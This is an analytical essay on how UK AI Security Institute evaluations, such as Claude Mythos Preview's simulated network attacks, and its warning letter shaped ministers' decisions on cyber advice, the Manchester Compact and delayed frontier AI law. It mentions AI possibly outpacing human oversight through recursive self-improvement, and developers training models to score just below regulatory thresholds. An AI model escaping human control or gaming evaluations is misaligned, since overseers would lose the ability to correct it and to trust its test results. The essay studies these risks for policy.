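This leaves out that the network was small, nobody was defending it and the model started with access to it. It also leaves out the uncertainty that comes with only ten attempts. A standard 95% confidence interval for three successes in ten attempts is about 11% to 60%, so the model's real success rate on that network could have been much lower or higher than 30%.

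AISI had not tested whether the model could break in from outside or avoid a competent security team, so the minister had most reason to check perimeter defences and security monitoring. A minister who heard only that AI can hack networks might conclude that defence was hopeless, or dismiss the warning as hype.

A sceptic could mislead the minister just as badly by saying that the model failed seven times out of ten, because attackers can try again. If each attempt had an independent 30% chance of success, five attempts would give an 83% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.7⁵), though on a real network the early failures might alert the defenders. The minister needs to know only that the model, starting inside a small, undefended test network, completed the attack in three of ten attempts, and that nobody yet knows how it would do against a real security team.

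Some public accounts kept the caveats. Computing's *Claude Mythos Preview shows “unprecedented” attack capability, warns AI Safety Institute* reported that AISI had tested an earlier version under controlled conditions, giving it explicit instructions and access. The New York Times, however, described a 32-step attack on a corporate network, which would take a skilled person 20 hours, without mentioning that the network was undefended.

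In November, Burnham read MPs the sentence in which AISI's directors said they believed, but were still "highly uncertain", that on the current course AI could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control it, as The Straits Times reported. But ITPro's headline, *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns*, doesn't mention the directors' uncertainty.

### How AISI measures the pace of change

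Even a careful briefing goes out of date. By December 2026, two newer models had taken over a better-protected test network in every completed run. A minister who still relied on the earlier figure of "three in ten" would have badly underestimated the danger.

AISI tracks this progress with a "time horizon", the length of task that a model can complete with a given reliability, measured by how long a human expert would need. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, from May 2026, uses a reliability of 80%. For example, AISI estimated that Claude Sonnet 4.5 would succeed 80% of the time at cyber tasks that take an expert 16 minutes.

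To calculate a doubling time, AISI gives models self-contained tasks, such as finding and exploiting a weakness in a website. It timed human experts on over a third of the tasks and asked experts to estimate how long the rest would take. It then calculates how a model's success rate changes with task length, and fits an exponential curve to the best models' results over time, which gives the doubling time.

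In November 2025 AISI estimated the doubling time at eight months. In February 2026 it revised the estimate to 4.7 months for the period since late 2024, when "reasoning" models (which work through a problem before answering) appeared. Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then did substantially better than either trend predicted. AISI could not tell whether these results were the start of a faster trend or a one-off jump.

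The measure has serious limits. AISI caps each model at 2.5 million tokens (the pieces of text it reads and writes) per task, which keeps the results comparable but understates what a well-funded attacker could get from the model. Without the cap, the best models succeed so often that AISI cannot calculate a time horizon. The longest task takes an expert 12 hours, and only six take eight hours or more, so the newest models are already at the limit of what the tests can measure. The tasks also cover only some of the skills a real attack needs.

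The trend is based on few models, but the February estimate stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months when AISI left out any one of them. Other researchers have found similar rates. Lyptus Research, an AI safety firm that tested models with the help of ten security professionals, put the doubling time at 5.7 months since 2024, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*. AISI calculated 4.2 months from the software results of METR, a non-profit that pioneered this kind of measurement. The agreement is reassuring, but all three estimates use much the same method and could share its faults.

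### What an 18-month law would face

Suppose a law takes 18 months from first draft to the day it applies. If task length doubles every *d* months, it grows by a factor of 2^(18/*d*) in that time. The last column shows what would happen to a time horizon that began at 16 minutes.

| Doubling time | Growth in 18 months | 16 minutes becomes |
|---|---|---|
| 8 months (AISI, November 2025) | 4.8 times | 1 hour 16 minutes |
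| 5.7 months (Lyptus Research) | 8.9 times | 2 hours 23 minutes |
| 4.7 months (AISI, February 2026) | 14 times | 3 hours 48 minutes |

These figures are only arithmetic, since AISI warns that its curve is neither a prediction nor a fixed law. But the gap between the first and last rows is a problem for anyone drafting legislation. AISI changed its estimate from one to the other in three months, and officials who had planned for the slower rate would have expected about a third of the growth implied by the faster one.

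Public debate can lag too. On 1 December 2026, ITPro used AISI's estimates from the previous November and February to explain Burnham's warning. At the rate estimated in February, task length would have roughly quadrupled since February.

Rapid AI progress would make some laws outdated much sooner than others. A rule for models that can complete a one-hour cyber task could apply to hardly any models when Parliament debates it and to most by the time it takes effect. A duty to report serious incidents within 24 hours would work the same way however capable the models become. Rapid progress is therefore a good argument against putting technical thresholds in an Act, but a much weaker argument against legislating at all.

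Parliament could leave such thresholds to regulations, which ministers make under powers given by an Act. The Act might require developers to have their most capable models tested, and regulations would define which models count. Ministers could then update the definition in weeks or months without a new Act. Scrutiny would be weaker, because MPs can usually approve or reject regulations but not amend them. Parliament would still have to pass the original Act, and ministers would have to use their powers in time.

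A standing technical body can respond faster because it does not have to assemble a team for each new model. AISI published its first findings on Mythos six days after Anthropic announced the model. According to 10 Downing Street, AISI is also due to publish details of proposed international standards before the G20 meets in Miami. Such standards can change as fast as AISI can rewrite them, but developers can ignore them unless a law or contract requires them to comply.

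Ministers could also agree in advance what evidence would make them act. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues propose this for the United States. They recommend setting thresholds for when AI that automates AI research is likely to pose severe risks. If developers crossed one, the government would give them incentives to move resources from the riskiest research to safety work or to spreading the benefits of existing AI. They are not certain that slowing development would do more good than harm, so for now they recommend only preparing for this step.

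A planned trigger lets ministers argue about the threshold calmly, before a crisis. Burnham had no such plan. Tom Ough of UnHerd, quoted in The Week, wrote that it took the attack on the Department for Work and Pensions and AISI's letter to get Burnham "truly exercised" about AI.

A reliable measure to use as a trigger is hard to find. AISI's time horizon would make a poor automatic trigger because it depends on the token limit and, for the best models, on six long tasks. A developer that knew the threshold might also train its model to score just below it. A safer trigger would use several kinds of evidence and start an urgent review by ministers, with a deadline, instead of an automatic ban.

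Much of the evidence on AI that helps to build its successors is missing. *Recursive Self-Improvement and Automated AI Research and Development* (Sarma, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) found that developers do not systematically report how much of their research they have automated or how much computing power they give to experiments directed by AI. Developers would have to start reporting these figures, by agreement or by law, before ministers could set a trigger based on either one.

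## From technical finding to government decision: three cases

Even when AISI tests a model carefully, explains the result clearly and reports it within days, ministers may still do what they had already planned. They may also do what AISI would have wanted, but for another reason. Three cases show how hard it is to tell whether AISI's work influenced a decision. In April 2026 ministers wrote to businesses after AISI tested Claude Mythos Preview. In November Burnham called for international limits on AI after AISI's directors wrote to him. Labour promised in 2024 to regulate the most powerful models by law, but had not introduced a bill by December 2026.

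### A test for uptake

Uptake, the use of technical advice in a decision, is hard for outsiders to see, because ministers decide in private and usually like to say that they followed the experts. We can still look for it with a test that has four conditions:

1. The advice came before the decision.
2. The decision-maker cites the advice.
3. The decision matches the content of the advice.
4. No other cause explains the decision as well.

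AISI also briefs officials privately, so its advice may reach a minister well before it is published. A public citation is easier to check than a private briefing, but it is weak evidence that the advice changed the decision. Suppose a minister cites advice in 90% of the decisions it changed and in 60% of the decisions he would have made anyway. A citation then multiplies the odds that the advice made a difference by only 1.5 (0.9 ÷ 0.6).

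A match between advice and a decision is better evidence that the advice had influence when both are specific. If AISI recommended that developers report dangerous behaviour within 24 hours and ministers then required exactly that, the match would be unlikely to be a coincidence. It would be much weaker evidence if AISI warned that AI was becoming more dangerous and a minister then expressed concern in a speech.

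Ruling out other causes is hardest, because it means asking what would have happened without the advice. If engineers report cracks in a bridge and a lorry falls through it the next day, the minister would close the bridge even without their report, though he may cite it.

The test will miss some influence. A minister might quietly drop a plan after a warning from AISI, which would leave no decision to examine. Companies also fix flaws that AISI reports to them, with no minister involved. If a case fails the test, AISI may still have had an influence, but it is unproven.

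### The Mythos evaluation and the letter to businesses

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in the week beginning 6 April 2026. AISI published its first findings six days after the announcement, and ministers wrote to business leaders on 15 April, at most three days after the findings came out.

AISI had given Mythos Preview a simulated company network to attack. The full attack had 32 steps and would take a skilled person about 20 hours. The model completed it in three of ten attempts. A newer version later succeeded at the same rate on Cooling Tower.

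If all 32 steps were equally hard and one failure ended the attempt, a model would need to succeed at each step about 96% of the time to finish three attempts in ten (0.963³² ≈ 0.3). At 98% per step, it would finish more than half. In real attempts, a model can often retry a failed step, but a small improvement in the model could still take it from finishing occasionally to finishing most of the time.

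As with Cooling Tower, nobody was defending the network and AISI gave the model access to it. The result therefore did not show that the model could get past a competent security team.

In *AI cyber threats*, Kendall and Jarvis (2026) told business leaders about AISI's finding but left out these limits. They also wrote that AISI thought frontier capabilities were doubling every four months, compared with every eight months previously. AISI had measured something narrower, the length of the cyber tasks that models could complete.

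The ministers asked every business leader to take three steps. Boards should discuss cyber risk at their next meeting and regularly after that, and rehearse their response to a serious attack. Companies should get Cyber Essentials, a government-backed certificate for protection against common attacks, and build its requirements into their supply chains. They should also follow the NCSC's advice and sign up to Early Warning, its free service that alerts organisations to possible attacks. To help make this affordable for small organisations, the ministers pointed them to a free toolkit and the free cyber insurance that comes with the certificate.

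Kendall and Jarvis acknowledged that these steps were the same "cyber hygiene measures" the government already recommended against traditional attacks. AISI's finding made ministers give the advice more urgently, but did not change it. The advice was still sensible. Mythos Preview had successfully attacked a network with nobody defending it, so companies with outdated software and weak passwords were most at risk from similar models.

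It is unclear whether anyone measured how businesses responded. The letter included no target or plan to check. The government could at least have compared the number of new Cyber Essentials certificates and Early Warning members before and after 15 April. It would still have been hard to credit the letter with an increase, because the head of the NCSC, Richard Horne, also urged organisations to improve their security in a Financial Times letter at the same time, according to techUK's *Government issues open letter to business leaders outlining AI cyber threats* (2026).

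The letter to businesses passes the easy parts of the test, since AISI's findings came first and ministers cited them. Its content is less closely tied to the findings, because ministers would have given much the same advice about any serious cyber threat. They also had another obvious reason to write, and would probably have done so even if AISI had never tested Anthropic's model. Ritchie reports in *Burnham should regulate AI at the model level* that the model had found thousands of previously unknown security flaws and that the Chancellor told banks to prepare for a major security event. The night before the letter, OpenAI had also announced that it was expanding its Trusted Access for Cyber programme.

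AISI's testing gave Kendall and Jarvis a reason to believe Anthropic. A developer has a commercial interest in describing its model as powerful, and a minister who repeated the company's claims unchecked could have ended up advertising its product. Kendall and Jarvis could instead tell businesses that the government's own scientists had tested the model. The technical finding had a modest effect, making ministers more confident in a warning they already had reason to give.

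The evaluation also attracted interest abroad. On 28 April Kendall said many countries wanted to learn from AISI's work (Reuters, *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says*, 2026). She wanted to work with France, Germany and Canada, and said that at a July meeting of AI security institutes Britain would publish best practice on evaluating models. It is unclear whether it did, as Burnham abolished her department that month.

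The government was much slower to do its own part. Kendall and Jarvis told businesses that the government would "shortly" publish the National Cyber Action Plan. After repeated delays, the plan was due on 9 December, almost eight months later.

### AISI's letter to the Prime Minister

Shortly before Burnham took office, Manthorpe found in *Andy Burnham's AI Question* that Burnham and his team did not see AI as a priority in itself, though they were not ignoring it. Four months later, Burnham read MPs a letter about AI that might build its own successors.

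| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 9 September | Burnham acknowledges in the Commons that AI poses risks to national security |
| Week of 23 November | A cyber attack on the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) forces services offline |
| 28 November | Burnham speaks to Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind |
| 29 November | AISI's directors write to Burnham |
| 30 November | Burnham reads from the letter at the Liaison Committee, announces his proposals and has the letter published |
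| 4 December | King Charles is due to host a meeting on principles for AI |

In their four-page letter, de Zoete and Burnikell warned about recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds more capable AI without human involvement. Companies were already using AI to build their next models, and AISI's directors saw evidence that this was accelerating. They were highly uncertain how far it would go, including whether AI could ever build new models without people.

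They also warned that the signs of recursive self-improvement might appear only after it had begun, according to UA.News' *British PM to create AI committee*, which relays a Politico report. If they are right, a government that waits for clear signs will act too late. But the same argument could justify almost any precaution, because a lack of warning signs would never count against it. It is a better reason to find out what is happening inside the companies than to stop them.

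The directors were more definite about the "significant limitations" of current safety techniques and the lack of evidence that those techniques would work on much more capable systems. According to UA.News, they also pointed out that AI companies were among those warning that the technology might already be crossing safety thresholds.

These points led to the tentative conclusion about AI outpacing human control that Burnham read to MPs. The letter described fairly confidently what companies do now and how limited their safeguards are, but its claims about the future were much less confident. None of the passages Burnham read recommended a particular policy.

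### The Liaison Committee and the Manchester Compact

The Liaison Committee consists of the MPs who chair other parliamentary committees, and its members can question a Prime Minister about any subject. At his first appearance before it, Burnham said he did not want to leave the wrong impression, because AI could be "a major force for good", but that it was at a tipping point, LBC reported.

Burnham's claim that the world is at an AI tipping point was more definite than the directors' conclusion, although he also read out their uncertainty. It is also unclear how much closer AISI thinks recursive self-improvement has come. A Reuters report in The Straits Times attributes the statement that the prospect "has come a lot closer in recent months" to the letter, but an Associated Press report published by WSOC-TV, *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point*, attributes it to Burnham.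 The difference matters because AISI's judgement about the speed of AI research carries more weight than a politician's.

Burnham then proposed the Manchester Compact, which he hopes G20 leaders will sign at their summit on 27 and 28 November 2027. 10 Downing Street described four guardrails for it:

- AI does what people want, and they can tell when it goes wrong and step in.
- Developers are open about risks and quick to report incidents.
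- Independent experts can check how developers manage the risks.
- AI serves the public good and stays out of the hands of people who would misuse it.

The guardrails are still broad aims. "Quick" could mean an hour or a month, and it is not clear who would appoint the independent experts or what they could do if a developer refused to let them in. Burnham admitted that waiting for the 2027 summit would be too late, so AISI's proposed standards are due before the Miami meeting. He also offered AISI's expertise to other countries. The United States could block or weaken an agreement. WSOC-TV quoted Donald Trump as writing in September that the only guardrail AI needs is a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT".

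Burnham announced a diplomatic campaign, a new AI Cabinet Committee and a set of principles one day after the date on AISI's letter. Officials can hardly have prepared all of this overnight. According to 10 Downing Street, Burnham's view of recursive self-improvement came from conversations with AISI and the heads of AI companies "over recent days". AISI may therefore have persuaded him before it wrote the letter. Or he may have largely made up his mind already and wanted AISI's reasons in writing before he faced MPs.

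The letter matches the guardrails, except for the one about the public good, which has no obvious source in the passages the press quoted. If safety techniques may not be good enough, people need to be able to step in when they fail. If signs of self-improvement could come late, governments need developers to tell them what they see. If nobody has reliable evidence that the techniques will work, independent experts ought to check.

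But the guardrails match Amodei's proposals nearly as well. In November he published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, on principles for AI laws. They included risk assessments, testing, audits and independent evaluators, according to IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'*. Burnham spoke to Amodei on 28 November, a day before the letter. He did not simply copy the essay, because his guardrails leave out Amodei's measures to manage the pace of frontier development. But we cannot tell from the guardrails whether Burnham got the idea of independent checks from AISI, Amodei or someone else, since many people had been recommending them for years.

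### What else moved Burnham

The attack on the DWP is the obvious alternative explanation. Burnham told MPs that its speed and nature suggested the attackers had used AI tools. There was no evidence that they had taken personal data, and benefit payments continued. Nobody had established who was responsible.

Public alarm had been growing for longer. In September Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, put the chance of AI threatening human survival within ten years at more than 10%, according to AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe*. In response, Burnham acknowledged the risks to national security in the Commons. In the last week of November, the Bank of England also flagged risks from frontier models. Burnham added that the NCSC had received more reports of AI-assisted attacks that month than in the previous six months combined. He gave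 no breakdown, and the increase may partly reflect victims and investigators looking harder for signs of AI.

Since Hubinger's warning did not produce anything like the November announcements, public alarm was probably not enough by itself. The attack, the calls and the letter then came within about a week of one another, so their timing does not show which mattered most. The content of Burnham's decisions is more helpful:

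| Decision | Most likely cause |
|---|---|
| Investigation of the attack and review of departments' cyber defences | The attack on the DWP |
| Warning about recursive self-improvement | AISI and the heads of AI companies |
| Guardrails on oversight and independent checks | AISI, Amodei and earlier proposals |
| Cabinet committee on AI | Unclear, though the attack probably made it urgent |

The cyber attack on the benefits system probably explains why Burnham gave so much attention to AI that week, and AISI helped to determine what he said about it. The attack alone was no reason to worry about AI that builds its own successors. AISI's letter connected the two, with more authority than a newspaper or a company selling models would have had. This is better evidence of uptake than the April case, when AISI's finding did not change the advice that ministers gave. It still falls short of the test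 because Amodei and Hassabis could have told Burnham much the same things.

AISI's proposed standards could provide clearer evidence of its influence. If they contain a specific reporting deadline or testing method that also appears in the final Compact, we will be able to trace that part of the agreement to AISI. If the Compact only repeats the four guardrails, we will learn nothing new about AISI's influence.

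### The promised law on the most powerful models

Labour's manifesto promised new rules for the few companies that develop the most powerful models, but did not say what the rules would be. Most of the strongest evidence for such rules came later, so AISI could not have used it to prompt the promise.

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 2024 | Labour promises binding regulation and wins the general election |
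| December 2025 | There is still no bill, and DSIT says AI is already regulated |
| April 2026 | After the Mythos evaluation, ministers refer businesses to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill |
| September 2026 | Dame Chi Onwurah asks Narayan whether the government is considering legal duties for developers |
| October 2026 | Narayan says the government will legislate "wherever necessary" |
| 30 November 2026 | Burnham promises to pass the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill and calls for the Manchester Compact |

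Ministers have not fully explained the delay in public. In December 2025, more than 100 parliamentarians were calling for binding rules, and DSIT responded that its existing framework could keep pace with the technology, according to City AM's *MPs push for stricter AI rules as UK lags*. That is a reason not to legislate at all, though the government was elected on a promise to do so. The supporter of regulation who wrote for LabourList that month was more charitable, attributing the delay to "competing priorities".

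Some of the pressure came from former ministers. Lord Browne, a former defence secretary, helped lead the campaign. Jonathan Berry, who as Viscount Camrose was AI minister when DSIT consulted on its white paper, wanted binding global rules with "tripwires", under which very powerful models would face compulsory tests and need an off switch. His government had declined to legislate, so he may have changed his mind, or may have found it easier to support binding rules once he no longer had to introduce them.

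The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill is the closest measure the government has. Its tougher rules for health, energy and water services, backed by higher fines, could limit the damage if someone used a frontier model to attack a hospital. But the rules would apply to the hospital and its suppliers, and would not require the model's developer to test it, report that it had behaved dangerously or delay its release.

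The amendment that 10 Downing Street announced on 30 November does not fill this gap. It would commit the government to reviewing whether the bill's rules should cover government services. Burnham announced it days after attackers forced a government department to take services offline, yet the government promised only to consider the most direct lesson of the attack. Government departments may need different rules from a water company, since fining a department would mostly move public money around. Ministers should therefore write the rules carefully, but they do not obviously need a review to decide whether departments should have rules at all.

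### Was there too little evidence?

Lack of evidence reasonably explains some of the early delay. Ritchie, who supports regulation, concedes that the case for it in 2024 depended heavily on what models might later be able to do. At the time, the best systems could only just search the web on their own. Parliament would have been making rules for dangers that few people had seen, with a good chance of choosing the wrong ones.

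By December 2025 this was a much weaker excuse. The UK government described AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* as "the clearest data yet" on what advanced models can do. The report found that models could complete hour-long software tasks more than 40% of the time, up from less than 5% two years earlier. DSIT published it in the same month that it defended the existing framework. AISI's evaluation of Mythos followed in April, and AI agents attacked real organisations that summer.

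Besides evidence about what models can do, a minister preparing a law needs to know whether voluntary commitments are failing, which rules would reduce the danger and how a regulator would tell whether a company had complied. The Royal Statistical Society told Narayan after DSIT's closure that Britain's regulatory framework had developed faster than the tools and skills needed to evaluate AI. It wanted better methods for measuring how a system's performance changes over time and differs between groups, and for explaining the uncertainty in the results. A regulator that cannot measure these things would struggle to defend a fine in court.

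This is a good objection to a law that requires every model to score below some level on a test, but a weak reason not to make developers report incidents, which they can do without new statistical methods. Stuart Harvey, the head of a data company, wants to go further and make transparency about training data a condition of operating in Britain, according to ITPro. His proposal might be too broad, but it doesn't depend on a reliable measure of danger either. If lack of evidence were the main obstacle, we might expect ministers to have introduced the simpler duties first.

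Different priorities explain the delay better. Ministers wanted AI to raise growth and improve public services, and a bill could have discouraged the companies whose investment and models they wanted. The White House opposed strict regulation of AI, and the campaigners urged Starmer to resist American pressure. By the summer of 2026 the American government could also restrict Britain's access to new models, which gave ministers another reason to avoid a quarrel. A complicated bill also takes up time in Parliament that ministers could use for something voters notice more.

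These reasons are fairly plausible, but they are mostly inferred from what the government was doing. A minister might also have honestly concluded that British law could do little about models on American servers. Without published reasons, MPs cannot tell whether ministers rejected the evidence, accepted it but cared more about growth, or never addressed the question. It is also unclear whether Narayan ever answered Onwurah's September letter.

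Ministers were willing to consider new rules for other kinds of AI harm. In the week of the parliamentarians' appeal, Kendall said she was "especially worried" about teenagers using chatbots, and she had started a review of gaps in the Online Safety Act, City AM reported. Parents already knew about chatbots, and ministers could build on an existing law and regulator. Ministers have neither advantage in regulating a model that might help someone attack a power station next year.

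AISI has not publicly recommended a bill, so the missing bill cannot fairly be called a rejection of its advice. Its scientists may have argued for a law in private, argued against one or taken no position, and the uptake test cannot distinguish among these. The case does show that years of published findings were not enough to make ministers keep a promise their own party had made.

### Which decisions came quickly

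Ministers responded within days when they could act largely on their own. Kendall and Jarvis could send a letter, and Burnham could make a speech or set up a committee. Decisions took longer when they needed agreement from people who might refuse.

| Decision | Time taken | Whose agreement it needed |
|---|---|---|
| Letter to businesses | At most three days after AISI published its findings | The ministers who signed it |
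| Guardrails and Cabinet committee | One day after the date of AISI's letter | Mainly the Prime Minister |
| National Cyber Action Plan | Due almost eight months after ministers promised it "shortly" | Several departments |
| Manchester Compact | Due a year after Burnham proposed it | The G20's members |
| Law on frontier AI | Not introduced more than two years after the promise | Cabinet and Parliament, with developers and the US likely to object |

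The action plan took most of the year, even though it needed no Act of Parliament and nobody seems to have opposed better cyber defences in principle. The Prime Minister changed and the government abolished DSIT during that time, so we can't attribute all of the delay to getting departments to agree.

The speed of the government's response does not seem to have depended on where AISI sat. AISI belonged to DSIT in April and to the Cabinet Office in November, and ministers responded publicly within days both times. The Prime Minister himself responded in November, which supporters of the reorganisation can cite in its favour. But he was also dealing with an attack on one of his departments, and Starmer had faced no such attack in April.

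Three cases are too few to establish a rule, and they are not a random sample. When officials read a warning and set it aside, they leave no public record comparable to a letter or speech. AISI may have had many more failures than these cases suggest, or more successes that were never publicised.

Another difference is that most of the quick decisions gave work or advice to the people an attack might hurt, while the missing frontier AI law would have put duties on the companies that build the models. Ministers told businesses to update their software and banks to prepare for trouble. In early December Narayan advised the public to open a second bank account "to add a bit of resilience", according to The Week.

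For cyber attacks, helping potential victims is often the right place to start. It works against attackers using any model, including one that a foreign developer has already released, and ministers don't have to persuade an American company first. But businesses can do little about the danger that AISI's directors described to Burnham. A company can patch its servers and rehearse for an attack, and a family can keep some money in another bank, but neither can check whether a developer in California still controls the system that is building its next model.
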